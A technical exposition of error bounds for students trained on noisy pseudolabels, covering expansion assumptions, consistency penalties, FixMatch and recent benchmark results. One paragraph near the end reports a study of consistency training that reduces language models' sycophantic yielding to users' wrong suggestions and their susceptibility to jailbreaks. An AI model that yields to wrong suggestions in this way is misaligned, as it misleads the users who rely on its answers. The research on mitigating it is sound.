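On the ring with 10 per cent teacher error, the bound is 6.25 per cent when μ = 0 and about 7.6 per cent when μ = 0.005. Once μ reaches about 0.014, the bound is no lower than the teacher's error. A better teacher lowers the bound in two ways, because it makes fewer mistakes and smaller sets of mistakes expand by a larger factor. With 5 per cent teacher error, c rises to 7.4 and the bound at μ = 0 falls to 1.6 per cent. With 15 per cent, the bound is 14.1 per cent, and at 16 per cent c drops to 3 and the bound equals the teacher's error. On this ring, the guarantee therefore stops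 at about half the teacher error that the limit of one third would allow.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to errors that count more in some classes than in others, with a penalty weighted to match. It also requires an expansion factor above 3. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the expansion and separation assumptions to justify keeping the noisy rare-class pseudolabels that many methods discard. The theorem only partly supports this, because a teacher that has seen few examples of a class may well mislabel more than a third of it, and a single such class violates Assumption 4.1.

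### Why a consistent student cannot keep many mistakes

Let α be the teacher's error rate on one class. This is also the weak error of the true labelling on that class. The proof is easiest to follow for a perfectly consistent student whose weak error is at most α. Let V be the set of inputs that teacher and student both get wrong, and suppose that P(V) > α/(c − 1).

If P(V) is greater than α/(c − 1), the neighbours of V that the teacher labels correctly have a higher probability than V, as the conversion from multiplicative to additive expansion showed. The student gives each of these neighbours the same wrong label as an adjacent member of V, so it disagrees with the teacher on all of them. It also disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's mistakes that it has corrected, which have probability α − P(V). Its weak error is therefore greater than P(V) + α − P(V) = α, which contradicts the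 starting point that this error is at most α. Hence P(V) is at most α/(c − 1).

On the ring, this limit is three cells. A student that kept four adjacent mistakes would have to mislabel the 26 cells within reach of them that the teacher labelled correctly. It would then disagree with the teacher on 32 cells, counting the six mistakes it corrected, whereas the true labelling disagrees on 10.

The student can also make new mistakes where the teacher was right. Each teacher mistake it keeps lowers its weak error by as much as each new mistake raises it. A student with a weak error of at most α therefore can't make more new mistakes than it keeps from the teacher, so its true error is at most 2α/(c − 1). The factor of 2 is why c has to exceed 3. If the student could only keep the teacher's mistakes, c above 2 would be enough.

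### Inputs on which the student is inconsistent

Real students are not perfectly consistent, so a neighbour of an input in V may not get the same wrong label. To account for this, Theorem A.2 calls an input x robust if the student gives everything in B(x) the same label as x. V now contains only the robust inputs that teacher and student both get wrong, and the proof counts every input that is not robust or on which the student disagrees with the teacher.

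All correctly labelled neighbours of V belong to this count. The robust ones share V's wrong label, so the student disagrees with the teacher there, and the others qualify because they are not robust. The teacher's mistakes outside V belong to it as well, since the student either corrects them or is not robust there. Under the additive expansion condition with threshold q and surplus δ, the count exceeds α + δ whenever P(V) > q. A student that keeps the count at or below α + δ therefore has P(V) ≤ q, and Wei and colleagues derive

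err(f, y) ≤ 2(q + R_B(f)) + err(f, ỹ) − α.

The penalty is multiplied by 2 because the student may misclassify non-robust inputs, and any teacher mistake it repeats on those inputs can offset a new mistake elsewhere.

The weights in L(f) come from this inequality. Multiplicative expansion implies the additive condition for a range of q, and the surplus δ grows with q. Wei and colleagues choose the smallest q for which the student meets the requirement on the count, q = (err(f, ỹ) + R_B(f))/(c − 1). Substituting this value gives exactly L(f). If the student is so inconsistent, or so far from the pseudolabels, that no permitted q is large enough, the triangle inequality gives err(f, y) ≤ L(f) directly.

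### Too cautious on the ring, no help on the island

On the ring, the student that minimises L makes no mistakes, although the bound allows an error of 6.25 per cent. Each cell is a neighbour of the next, so a perfectly consistent student must give every cell the same label. The correct label disagrees with the teacher on 10 per cent of the cells and the arc's label disagrees on 90 per cent, so minimising L selects the correct one. The bound is loose because the theorem assumes expansion only for sets as small as the teacher's errors and follows the neighbour links for a single step. Wei and colleagues note that expansion for sets of up to half a class would give a stronger guarantee for students with a low penalty.

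The consistency penalty cannot correct the detached island if the teacher mislabels all of it. Suppose that the teacher mislabels all 5 island cells and an arc of 10 cells on the ring. Compare the true labelling with a student that is right on the ring but copies the teacher on the island. Both are perfectly consistent, since no transformation set reaches from the island to the ring. The true labelling has a weak error of 15 per cent, and the student has one of 10 per cent. The student therefore has the lower objective for any weights on the two terms, and more data would not change that. The island's labels can improve only through something outside the objective, such as a few true labels there or a network that cannot represent the mistake.

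Theorem A.2 gives the right answer here. The additive condition holds with q = 0.05, so the student that copies the island has an error of at most 2 × 5 + 10 − 15 = 5 per cent, which is exactly the size of the island.

### Learning the classes without pseudolabels

The bound of max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ for learning without labels applies to a student that minimises R_B(f) alone. To rule out a student that gives every input the same label, Wei and colleagues require it to predict each class with probability greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · R_B(f). They also assume that every set of up to half a class expands by a factor c > 1, and that the smallest true class has probability greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

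A factor just above 1 is enough here because the student is not being fitted to wrong pseudolabels. Suppose the student splits a true class, and let U be the robust part of the minority. U takes up at most half of the class, so if c is below 2, its neighbours outside U have total probability at least (c − 1) · P(U). None of these neighbours can be robust, because a robust neighbour would share the label of a member of U and so already belong to U. Hence (c − 1) · P(U) ≤ R_B(f), and a student with a small penalty can split off only a small minority. Adding the non-robust inputs, which may also be wrong, gives the factor c/(c − 1).

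For sets of up to half the ring, c is 1.64, so with μ = 0.005 the label-free theorem bounds the error at 1.3 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for the pseudolabel theorem. Its bound is tighter because it makes stronger assumptions, namely that large sets expand too and that the student satisfies the constraint on class sizes.

### From the population to a training set

All these results concern error rates and penalties on the population, but in practice only n training inputs are available. Theorem 3.7 connects the two through the all-layer margin of a neural network. This margin is defined by disturbing all the network's layers at once, each in proportion to the size of its input. The margin m(f, x, k) is the size of the smallest combined disturbance that makes the network give x a label other than k, or zero if the network already does so. The robust version, m_B(f, x), is the smallest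 value of m(f, x′, f(x)) over all points x′ in B(x).

With high probability, every network f of the given architecture and every t > 0 satisfy

R_B(f) ≤ P̂(m_B(f, x) ≤ t) + Õ(Σ_k √w · ‖W_k‖ / (t√n)) + ζ.

P̂ is the share of training inputs, w is the width of the widest hidden layer, and ‖W_k‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer k. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, and ζ is a smaller term that also shrinks as n grows. A larger t lowers the second term but counts more training inputs as too fragile. For a fixed t, quadrupling the data halves the second term. A similar inequality bounds the weak error, and substituting both bounds into Lemma 4.2 gives a guarantee for finite data.

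The theorem does not establish that gradient descent finds a network with low weak error and large margins. Engineers cannot check every point of B(x), so practical methods test one or a few transformations of each input. The argument also requires that some network of the chosen architecture closely match the true labelling with a good margin, because otherwise the true labelling would not be among the candidates. Wei and colleagues show that the margin is large when the network's layers respond only moderately to small changes, and they cite earlier findings that trained networks tend to behave this way.

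If the engineer could generate paraphrases of the film reviews, a consistency penalty over them would raise the loss of the bag-of-words student, because its label for the "burden" review changes with a single word. The penalty is less necessary for the SentenceBERT student.

### Consistency training before and after the theorem

Practitioners were using consistency penalties before this theory existed. In virtual adversarial training (VAT), Miyato and colleagues searched for the small change to an input that most alters the network's prediction, and penalised the resulting difference in prediction. Of the practical methods, VAT is the closest to R_B, which is also based on the worst case. Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), by Xie and colleagues, instead trains a network to make the same prediction for an unlabelled input and an augmented copy of it.

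FixMatch (Sohn et al., 2020) combines the pseudolabel and the consistency requirement in one loss. The network predicts a label for a weakly augmented picture, then trains to give the same label to a strongly augmented version. *SemAlign* (2026) gives random flips and shifts as examples of weak augmentation, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, as an example of strong augmentation. FixMatch uses a pseudolabel only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) tries thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, because the choice can affect accuracy substantially.

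The theorem describes these methods only approximately. The teacher in the theorem is fixed, but FixMatch updates its pseudolabels as the network learns. FixMatch and UDA also sample their augmentations instead of finding the worst one, so later theory requires consistency only on average.

Wei and colleagues tested their objective by adding its parts one at a time. In each of six tasks, a teacher trained on one image dataset labelled another. In one task, for example, a teacher trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) labelled photographed house numbers (SVHN). The table gives the percentage accuracy on the second dataset.

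| Task | Teacher | Pseudolabels only | + VAT | + hidden-layer margin | + ignoring some pseudolabels | All of these without pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 20.6 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
| SynDigits → SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 83.6 |
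| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 42.8 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.6 |

The hidden-layer step also applies the adversarial changes to the network's inner layers, to enlarge the all-layer margin. Ignoring some pseudolabels addresses a flaw in the practical loss, which discourages the student from being confident in a prediction that differs from the pseudolabel. Small changes can then easily flip that prediction. Wei and colleagues therefore drop the pseudolabels the student fits worst and reward confident predictions on those inputs instead.

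Every addition raised accuracy on every task. VAT alone added 19 points on MNIST-M but only 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Without pseudolabels, the student did worse than the teacher on five of the six tasks, although it still trained on the labelled source images. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best accuracies reached during training, measured on the same validation data used for tuning. All come from single runs except the results for ignoring some pseudolabels.

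These experiments support the objective better than they support the theorem. In three of the tasks, the teacher mislabels more than 40 per cent of the pictures, so its error on at least one class must exceed a third, which violates Assumption 4.1. The student still improved on these tasks, and its largest gain, from 57.3 to 93.8 per cent accuracy, was on one of them. Plain pseudolabelling, which has no explicit consistency penalty, also beat the teacher every time, perhaps because networks are already fairly consistent under small changes.

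### Recent evidence

Consistency training can still improve a pretrained network, mainly when labels are few. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that adapt a frozen pretrained vision model by training a small number of extra weights. With four labelled pictures per class on CIFAR-100, training on the labels alone gave an accuracy of 64.4 per cent, plain pseudolabelling 66.4 and FixMatch 77.3. With two per class on Food-101, plain pseudolabelling lowered accuracy from the labels-only 61.6 per cent to 58.4, while FixMatch raised it to 75.1. FixMatch's advantage was smaller with 100 labels per class on CIFAR-100, where training on the labels alone gave 84.6 per cent, plain pseudolabelling 84.8 and FixMatch 86.4.

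The results are less favourable on tasks that are hard for pretrained models. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) assembled six such tasks in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* and tuned every method without a labelled validation set. Averaged over twelve settings, FixMatch scored 53.7 per cent with the pretrained model CLIP, while training on the labelled pictures alone scored 55.7. With another model, DINOv2, the scores were 47.6 and 56.0. FixMatch with DINOv2 lowered the score on judging distance in driving scenes from 46.7 to 14.8 per cent in the setting with fewer labels, but raised it on satellite photographs in the setting with more.

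Separation may explain this. A rescaled satellite photograph of a harbour still shows a harbour, but rescaling a street scene may change how far away a car appears to be. If the augmentations included such changes, μ would be large for the driving task, and a consistent student would necessarily make errors. Zhang, Mai and colleagues got better averages, about 61 per cent with either model, by combining the predictions of several adapted models into one set of pseudolabels. This lowers the teacher's error directly, without a consistency penalty.

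For language models, the transformation can be a paraphrase. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics questions without answers. The model answered each question and a paraphrase of it eight times, and the majority answer to one version became the pseudolabel for the other. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 81.2 per cent on the MATH500 test. The score was 79.8 after training on the original questions alone with their majority answers, and 80.2 after training on both versions, each with its own majority answer. On the easier GSM8K test, the three scores were 93.7, 89.8 and 93.5, so nearly all of the gain there came from adding the paraphrased questions.

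Their experiments also show that, without a fixed teacher, a model learning from its own current majority answers can drift towards giving the same wrong answer every time. One model correctly calculated a sum as 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. Such a model has no consistency penalty and no weak error, because its pseudolabels have changed along with it. Swapping labels between paraphrases prevented this collapse on one training set but not on a larger one. Taking the pseudolabels from a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the model prevented it on both. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) likewise combines a slowly averaged teacher with consistency between weak and strong augmentations to limit the harm from noisy pseudolabels.

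Consistency can also be the only training objective. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a language model's own answer to a plain question as the training target for the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model then gave in to such suggestions less often and was no less accurate on the plain questions. With a variant that trains the model's internal activations to match, a 2-billion-parameter model resisted the suggestion in 64 per cent of cases, up from 49 per cent. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method assumes the model behaves well on the plain prompts and can otherwise make it consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they therefore kept only prompts to which the model's original response was safe.

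## Expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled inputs under a weak teacher

The theorem of Wei and colleagues assumes a teacher that labels every input and mislabels less than a third of each class. The two-word rule labels only 6 per cent of the film reviews. Lang and colleagues point out that if every missing label counted as wrong, the theorem would require the teacher to label at least two thirds of each class. They instead analyse the covered inputs S_i and the uncovered inputs T_i separately, using an expansion condition that compares two chosen parts of a class. For the covered inputs, these parts are the correctly labelled S_i^good and the wrongly labelled S_i^bad.

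Their student trains only on the pseudolabels, without a consistency penalty. The bounds still depend on the student's consistency, which is not guaranteed.

### Shares instead of probabilities

Let A and B be two sets of inputs. The pair (A, B) satisfies (c_rel, q)-expansion if

P(N(U) | A) > c_rel · P(U | B) for every U ⊆ B with P(U | B) > q.

U is a subset of B, and the condition sets a minimum on the share of A that its neighbours make up. If U makes up 20 per cent of B and c_rel is 0.5, its neighbours must make up more than 10 per cent of A. Sets below the threshold q are again exempt, but q is now a share of B rather than of the whole class.

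U can be all of B. In that case, U's share of B is 1 and its neighbours cover at most all of A, so c_rel cannot exceed 1. By contrast, Wei and colleagues' factor c is never below 1.

On the ring of 100 cells with a mislabelled arc of 10, where N(x) extends 16 cells each way, c was 4.2. If A is the 90 correctly labelled cells and B is the arc, then 32 of the cells in A are neighbours of the arc, so c_rel is 32/90, or about 0.36. Multiplying c_rel by P(A)/P(B), which is 9, gives 3.2, the ratio of correctly labelled neighbours to mislabelled cells. Expansion in the earlier sense can therefore be strong even when c_rel is 0.36.

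### Only sets that a student can produce

The correction theorem of Lang and colleagues needs expansion in the other direction, from correctly labelled inputs into wrongly labelled ones. On the ring, B is then the 90 correctly labelled cells and A is the arc. In B, 58 cells are more than 16 cells away from the arc, so they have no mislabelled neighbour. If every subset of B had to expand, these 58 cells would make c_rel zero for any q below 0.64. Other teachers are likely to leave similar regions, such as a group of correctly labelled reviews with no mislabelled paraphrases.

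Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring expansion only for sets that some student can produce. Let F be the hypothesis class, meaning the collection of classifiers from which training selects the student. An input x now counts as robust for a student f only if f gives the same label to everything in N(x), and not just in the smaller set B(x). Each student in F then contributes one set to each of two families:

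- M(B, F) contains, for each f in F, the robust inputs in B that f gets wrong.
- M′(B, F) contains, for each f in F, the robust inputs in B that f gets right.

The correction theorem uses the family M′(S_i^good, F). If F contains only perfectly consistent students, each gives the whole ring a single label, so the family consists of the full set of 90 cells and the empty set. The neighbours of the 90 cells include the entire arc, so c_rel = 1.

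Adding the student that copies the teacher lowers c_rel from 1 to 0, although the distribution and the neighbourhoods stay the same. This student gives different labels to some neighbouring cells near the arc, so it is robustly correct on exactly the 58 remote cells, and that set now has to expand. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the data, the neighbourhoods and the student together.

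Lang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some student in F matches the teacher on all of S. If a correctly labelled input has a wrongly labelled neighbour of the same class, a student that copies the teacher gives the two inputs different labels, so it is not robust at either of them. The set where the copying student is both robust and correct therefore contains only inputs without wrongly labelled neighbours, and such a set does not expand into S_i^bad at all. If the set is small enough for the threshold q to exempt it, the copying student violates a separate condition that the theorem places on students.

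The bag-of-words student, for example, can copy the two-word rule exactly, so the expansion condition fails for it whatever the reviews are like.

A richer hypothesis class adds sets to the family, which can lower c_rel but never raise it. It can also contain a student with a lower weak error, which makes the bound smaller. Lang and colleagues see this trade-off as consistent with benchmark results in which richer students do better on some tasks and more restricted students do better on others.

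For a large neural network, F can be restricted to the classifiers that a given training procedure produces from different samples of the data. Without this restriction, the trade-off seems to rule out any guarantee, since the network could probably memorise the teacher's labels. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which students had the capacity to match their teachers but did not, possibly because of how they were optimised. Restricting F in this way makes expansion more plausible, but changing the training procedure can then change c_rel.

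### The correction bound

Let α stand for α_i, the teacher's error rate on S_i, and let ν be the share of S_i on which the student is not robust. Theorem B.1 of Lang and colleagues makes two assumptions:

- The family M′(S_i^good, F) satisfies (c_rel, q)-expansion on the pair (S_i^bad, S_i^good), for some c_rel above 0.
- The inputs on which the student either disagrees with the teacher or is not robust make up at most 1 − q − α of S_i.

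The student's true error then satisfies

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ [err(f, ỹ | S_i) − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αν] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c_rel / (1 − α + c_rel · α).

The proof is easiest to follow when the student is robust everywhere (ν = 0). Let g and b be the shares of S_i^good and S_i^bad, respectively, that the student gets right.

The student's correct answers on S_i^good are one of the sets that must expand, provided that g exceeds q. The second assumption takes care of this. Correctly labelled inputs make up 1 − α of S_i, and the student disagrees with the teacher on at most 1 − q − α. It therefore agrees with a correct pseudolabel on at least q of S_i, which is q/(1 − α) of S_i^good. (The published proof multiplies by 1 − α at this step where it should divide, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

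By expansion, the neighbours of these correct answers fill at least c_rel · g of S_i^bad. The student gives each neighbour the same label as the correct answer next to it. Both inputs belong to class i, so that label is right for the neighbour too. Hence

b ≥ c_rel · g.

The teacher is wrong on all of S_i^bad, so the student has corrected at least this share of the teacher's mistakes.

The next step expresses b in terms of the student's overall accuracy, which is (1 − α)g + αb. Since g is at most b/c_rel, the overall accuracy is at most b/c′. This is where c′ comes from, and it gives

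b ≥ c′ · (1 − err(f, y | S_i)).

Finally, with two classes, the earlier formula for the true error becomes

err(f, y | S_i) = err(f, ỹ | S_i) + α − 2αb,

and with more classes the left-hand side is at most the right-hand side. Inserting the lower bound on b and solving for the true error gives the theorem. If the student is not robust everywhere, some of its correct answers may not spread to their neighbours. The accuracy in the bound on b then drops by up to ν, which adds the term 2c′αν.

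The bound has no term for μ, the share of inputs with close variants in another class, because expansion here counts only neighbours within class i. Overlap between classes affects the bound through ν instead, because a student that correctly labels two neighbours with different true labels is not robust at either.

### From copied errors to random ones

Suppose that the teacher's error rate is 0.10, the student's weak error is 0.12 and the student is robust everywhere. For c_rel = 0.8, c′ is 0.8/0.98, or about 0.816, and the bound is

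(0.12 − 0.10 × 0.633) / (1 − 0.163) ≈ 0.068.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the student is more accurate than its teacher. For c_rel = 0.3, however, c′ is about 0.323 and the bound is 0.166, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

An example with 1,000 covered reviews of one class illustrates the difference. The teacher labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 120 of the 1,000. The table shows the least favourable way to distribute these disagreements for each value of c_rel.

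| c_rel | Student's mistakes among the 900 | Student's mistakes among the 100 | Bound on true error (Theorem B.1) | Simplified bound (Theorem 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 93 | 73 | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.643 | 60 | 40 | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 24 | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 7.0% |

Without expansion, all 120 disagreements may be new mistakes, and the bound is the triangle inequality. As c_rel rises, more of the disagreements have to be corrections. At c_rel = 1 the bound becomes

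err(f, y | S_i) ≤ (err(f, ỹ | S_i) − α) / (1 − 2α),

which is the relation between true and weak error for pseudolabels flipped at random with probability α. So c_rel places a teacher whose errors follow a rule on a scale between errors that the student could copy completely and errors that are as harmless as coin tosses.

Co-training under Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption reaches the upper end of this scale. The teacher uses only the view x₁, and the student uses only x₂. Lang and colleagues define the neighbours of an input as all inputs with the same x₂, so the student gives neighbours the same label and is robust everywhere. Independence implies that the student is correct on the same fraction of S_i^good as of S_i^bad. Therefore c_rel = 1 with q = 0, and Theorem B.1 reproduces Blum and Mitchell's bound.

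For a robust student, the bound is below the teacher's error rate whenever

err(f, ỹ | S_i) < 2α(1 − α)c′.

With α = 0.10, the weak error has to be below 14.7 per cent for c_rel = 0.8 and below 5.8 per cent for c_rel = 0.3. It also cannot fall below α · c_rel, which is 3 per cent for c_rel = 0.3, because a robust student has to correct some of the teacher's mistakes. A student that reaches this 3 per cent minimum has a true error of at most 7 per cent. Even weak expansion can therefore guarantee an improvement, but only for a student that fits the pseudolabels closely.

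Theorem 4.1, which Lang and colleagues present as their main result on correction, is a simpler and looser version:

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) · ν + err(f, ỹ | S_i) + α(1 − (3/2)c_rel).

The simplified bound requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the student may disagree with the teacher or fail to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3c_rel · α)/4 of S_i. For a robust student, the second condition guarantees that g is at least 75 per cent. The student then corrects at least ¾c_rel of the teacher's mistakes, and because each correction counts twice in the relation between the two errors, the factor of ¾ becomes 3/2. In the example with c_rel = 0.8, g is at least 95 per cent, but the simplified bound uses only 75 per cent and therefore guarantees no improvement.

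### Spreading mistakes or spreading correct answers

Wei and colleagues' proof uses the opposite direction of expansion, from the mistakes that the student shares with the teacher into correctly labelled inputs. To compare the two arguments, Lang and colleagues restate the earlier result with relative expansion, as Theorem C.2. The family M(S_i^bad, F), which contains robust mistakes, now has to expand on the pair (S_i^good, S_i^bad) with

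c_rel > α/(1 − α).

This threshold means that the correctly labelled neighbours of a set of mistakes must have more total probability than the set itself. If U makes up a share u of S_i^bad, it has probability αu within S_i, and its neighbours in S_i^good have probability greater than (1 − α) · c_rel · u. This is guaranteed to exceed αu only if c_rel is at least α/(1 − α).

The threshold is about 0.11 for a teacher that is wrong on 10 per cent of S_i, 0.43 for one that is wrong on 30 per cent, and close to 1 as α approaches ½. Lang and colleagues prove in Lemma C.3 that the original additive condition already implies this threshold, so it isn't a by-product of the restatement. Theorem B.1, by contrast, applies for any c_rel above 0. This matters for the film reviews, where Lang and colleagues' estimate for positive reviews is below the threshold in one direction but well above 0 in the other.

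When Theorem C.2 does apply, it can give a much better bound. Let c̃ = c_rel(1 − α)/α, the number of correctly labelled neighbours that expansion guarantees per mistake, weighted by probability. The theorem covers students that disagree with the teacher or are not robust on at most α(1 + q(c̃ − 1)) of S_i, and for them

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ 2(qα + ν) + err(f, ỹ | S_i) − α.

The next table again uses a teacher error of 0.10 and a weak error of 0.12. It assumes that expansion holds for sets of every size, so q can take the smallest value for which the student qualifies. In the rows with ν = 5 per cent, the non-robust inputs do not overlap with those where student and teacher disagree.

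| c_rel in the direction used | ν | Correct answers spread (Theorem B.1) | Mistakes spread (Theorem C.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 7.8% | 14.3% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 16.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 20.2% | does not apply |

The two values of c_rel in a row describe different properties of the data, so a dataset can have a high value in one direction and a low one in the other. Still, for a fully robust student, spreading mistakes gives the stronger guarantee, because a student that keeps a mistake must contradict many correct pseudolabels. This advantage disappears when the student is inconsistent on a few per cent of inputs, because Theorem C.2 multiplies ν by at least 2, whereas the factor in Theorem 4.1 is 2α/(1 − 2α), which is 0.25 for α = 0.10 and is below 2 whenever α is below one third.

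Lang and colleagues also argue that Theorem B.1 covers more students than Theorem C.2. With q = 0, Theorem C.2 covers only students whose weak error is at most α. Under the co-training assumption, α is also the lowest weak error any student can have, and training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to reach it exactly. In the same setting, Theorem B.1 covers students with a weak error of up to 1 − α.

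q does not have to be 0, which weakens the objection. A family that expands for sets of every size also expands for sets larger than any chosen q, so one can choose q to suit the student after training. In the co-training setting, the smallest suitable value is q = (err(f, ỹ | S_i) − α)/(1 − 2α), and substituting it into Theorem C.2 gives exactly the bound in Theorem B.1. The substantive differences are the threshold on c_rel and the penalty for non-robust inputs.

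Isolated mistakes also affect the two directions differently. In the example of the ring of 95 cells with a detached island of 5, the teacher mislabels the island and an arc of 10 cells. For perfectly consistent students, the correct answers on the ring reach the whole arc but not the island. That is 10 of the 15 mislabelled cells, so c_rel = 2/3. The island lowers c_rel in proportion to its share of the teacher's mistakes. In the opposite direction, expansion holds only if q is at least 1/3, which exempts the island. For the student that copies the teacher only on the island, Theorem B.1 gives a bound of 5 per cent, as does Theorem A.2 of Wei and colleagues.

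The weights in Wei and colleagues' objective L(f) depend on the expansion factor c, so their final guarantee requires knowing c before training. Theorem B.1 applies to any student in F that meets its conditions, and c_rel appears only in the bound, so it can be estimated after training. However, nothing in the training objective then makes the student robust, so its consistency has to come from elsewhere, such as its pretrained features.

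## Error bounds for inputs the teacher left unlabelled

The correction theorem applies only to inputs that have a pseudolabel. The two-word rule gives pseudolabels to 6 per cent of the film reviews, so the student's overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the other 94 per cent, which are not used in its training. Importance weighting, a standard remedy when training inputs differ from the inputs of interest, does not help here. It gives more weight to the training inputs that resemble the rest, which works only if the two groups overlap, and no review is in both S and T.

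### Two bounds that need labels almost everywhere

Lang and colleagues show in their Proposition 3.2 that Wei and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of at least two thirds, because missing labels must count as mistakes. Wrong pseudolabels raise this requirement. If the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of the covered inputs, it must cover more than 74 per cent of each class.

Even with enough coverage, the theorem bounds only the student's average error over covered and uncovered inputs together. If the teacher covers 90 per cent of each class and mislabels a tenth of the covered inputs, 19 per cent of the class counts as mistakes. The expansion factor is then at most 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and the bound on the student's error is at best 8.9 per cent. Uncovered inputs make up only a tenth of the class, so the student could mislabel 89 per cent of them without exceeding the bound.

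The bound for hand-written rules in *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which came to about 98 per cent on the review example, has a different weakness. The method combines the votes of several rules into a probability for each label, and the bound adds the student's weak error to the average gap between these probabilities and the true ones. When no rule has voted on a review, the best available probabilities are ½ and ½, while the true ones are 1 and 0. The two differences add up to 1, the largest possible error rate. On covered reviews, the gap is 2α where the pseudolabel is right and 2(1 − α) where it is wrong, which averages to 4α(1 − α).

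This gives the expression in Proposition 3.1 of Lang and colleagues, P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T). Their version favours the earlier result, because they set the student's weak error to zero and used an intermediate step of its proof. The final version in *Fast and Three-rious* replaces the gap with a larger quantity based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In either version, the gap measures how well the rules predict the truth, so it is the same whether the student has learned to recognise praise or has memorised two words.

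### Labels that spread between subpopulations

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) had already used expansion to prove a guarantee for inputs without useful labels. It studies domain adaptation, where a teacher has learned from a source distribution and the student has to do well on a target distribution with only unlabelled inputs. The source corresponds to S and the target to T. The paper divides each class into subpopulations, each with a source part and a target part. In one example, the source part is poodles eating dog food and the target part is Labradors eating meat.

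They assume that, within each subpopulation, every set of up to half the probability expands by a factor c > 1. On each source part, the correct label must also be more common among the teacher's answers than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. The teacher may be wrong about the entire target, because the student ignores its answers there. Among all students with R_B(f) ≤ μ, training selects the one that disagrees least with the teacher on the source. R_B is the consistency penalty from before, now measured on an equal mixture of source and target, and μ is an upper bound on the penalty of the true labelling. The selected student satisfies

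err(f, y | T) ≤ max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8λμ/γ,

where λ limits how much more common a subpopulation can be in the target than in the source.

The proof resembles the one for learning classes without pseudolabels. A student with such a small penalty must give the same label to nearly all of a typical subpopulation. If that label is wrong, the student disagrees with the teacher on the source part more often than the true labelling does, by roughly γ. The true labelling also satisfies the constraint, so the selected student cannot disagree with the teacher more overall than the true labelling does. It can therefore choose the wrong label only for subpopulations whose total probability is small.

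The teacher's error rate affects this bound only through γ. With two classes, a teacher that is wrong on 10 per cent of each source part has γ = 0.8, and the bound is 30μ when c = 2 and λ = 1. If the teacher is wrong on 40 per cent, γ is 0.2 and the bound is 120μ, which still goes to zero as μ does. Wei and colleagues' bound does not go to zero with μ, because it keeps a term proportional to the teacher's error.

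In exchange, the student has to be extremely consistent, because R_B is based on the worst case. A bound of 30μ exceeds 100 per cent once μ is above about 3.3 per cent. Lang and colleagues object that students do well on unlabelled inputs without any adversarial training, so a theory that requires worst-case consistency probably fails to cover most of the cases it should explain.

Cai and colleagues also used a milder form of consistency in their experiment. They trained FixMatch, which samples its augmentations, on an image task where the source and target contain different subclasses of the same broad classes. FixMatch reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on the target, compared with 56.7 for training on the source alone and 64.0 for the better of two methods that make the source and target features similar. All the networks started from the same pretrained features. The result suggests that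 consistency carries labels across subpopulations, but FixMatch did not enforce the theorem's constraint.

### Mistakes on T contradict the teacher on S

Lang and colleagues derive their simplest bound for T_i (Theorem B.3) from one direction of relative expansion. The theorem assumes that M(T_i, F), the family of robust mistakes on T_i, satisfies (c_rel, q)-expansion on the pair (S_i^good, T_i). This means that if a set in the family makes up a share u > q of T_i, its neighbours make up more than c_rel · u of S_i^good, the correctly labelled inputs.

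Consider an uncovered review that calls a film magnificent. A student that calls it negative, and is robust there, must also call the paraphrase with "incredible" negative. The teacher labels that paraphrase positive, so the student's mistake on T shows up as a disagreement on S. The same holds for every neighbour in S_i^good of a robust mistake. The correctly labelled inputs make up 1 − α of S_i, where α again stands for α_i, and therefore

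err(f, ỹ | S_i) ≥ (1 − α) · c_rel · u.

Dividing by (1 − α) · c_rel gives an upper limit on u. If u is at most q, the expansion condition does not apply, but then q itself is the limit. The proof counts all inputs on which the student is not robust as mistakes. Writing ν_T for their share of T_i, the result is

err(f, y | T_i) ≤ ν_T + max{q, err(f, ỹ | S_i) / (c_rel(1 − α))}.

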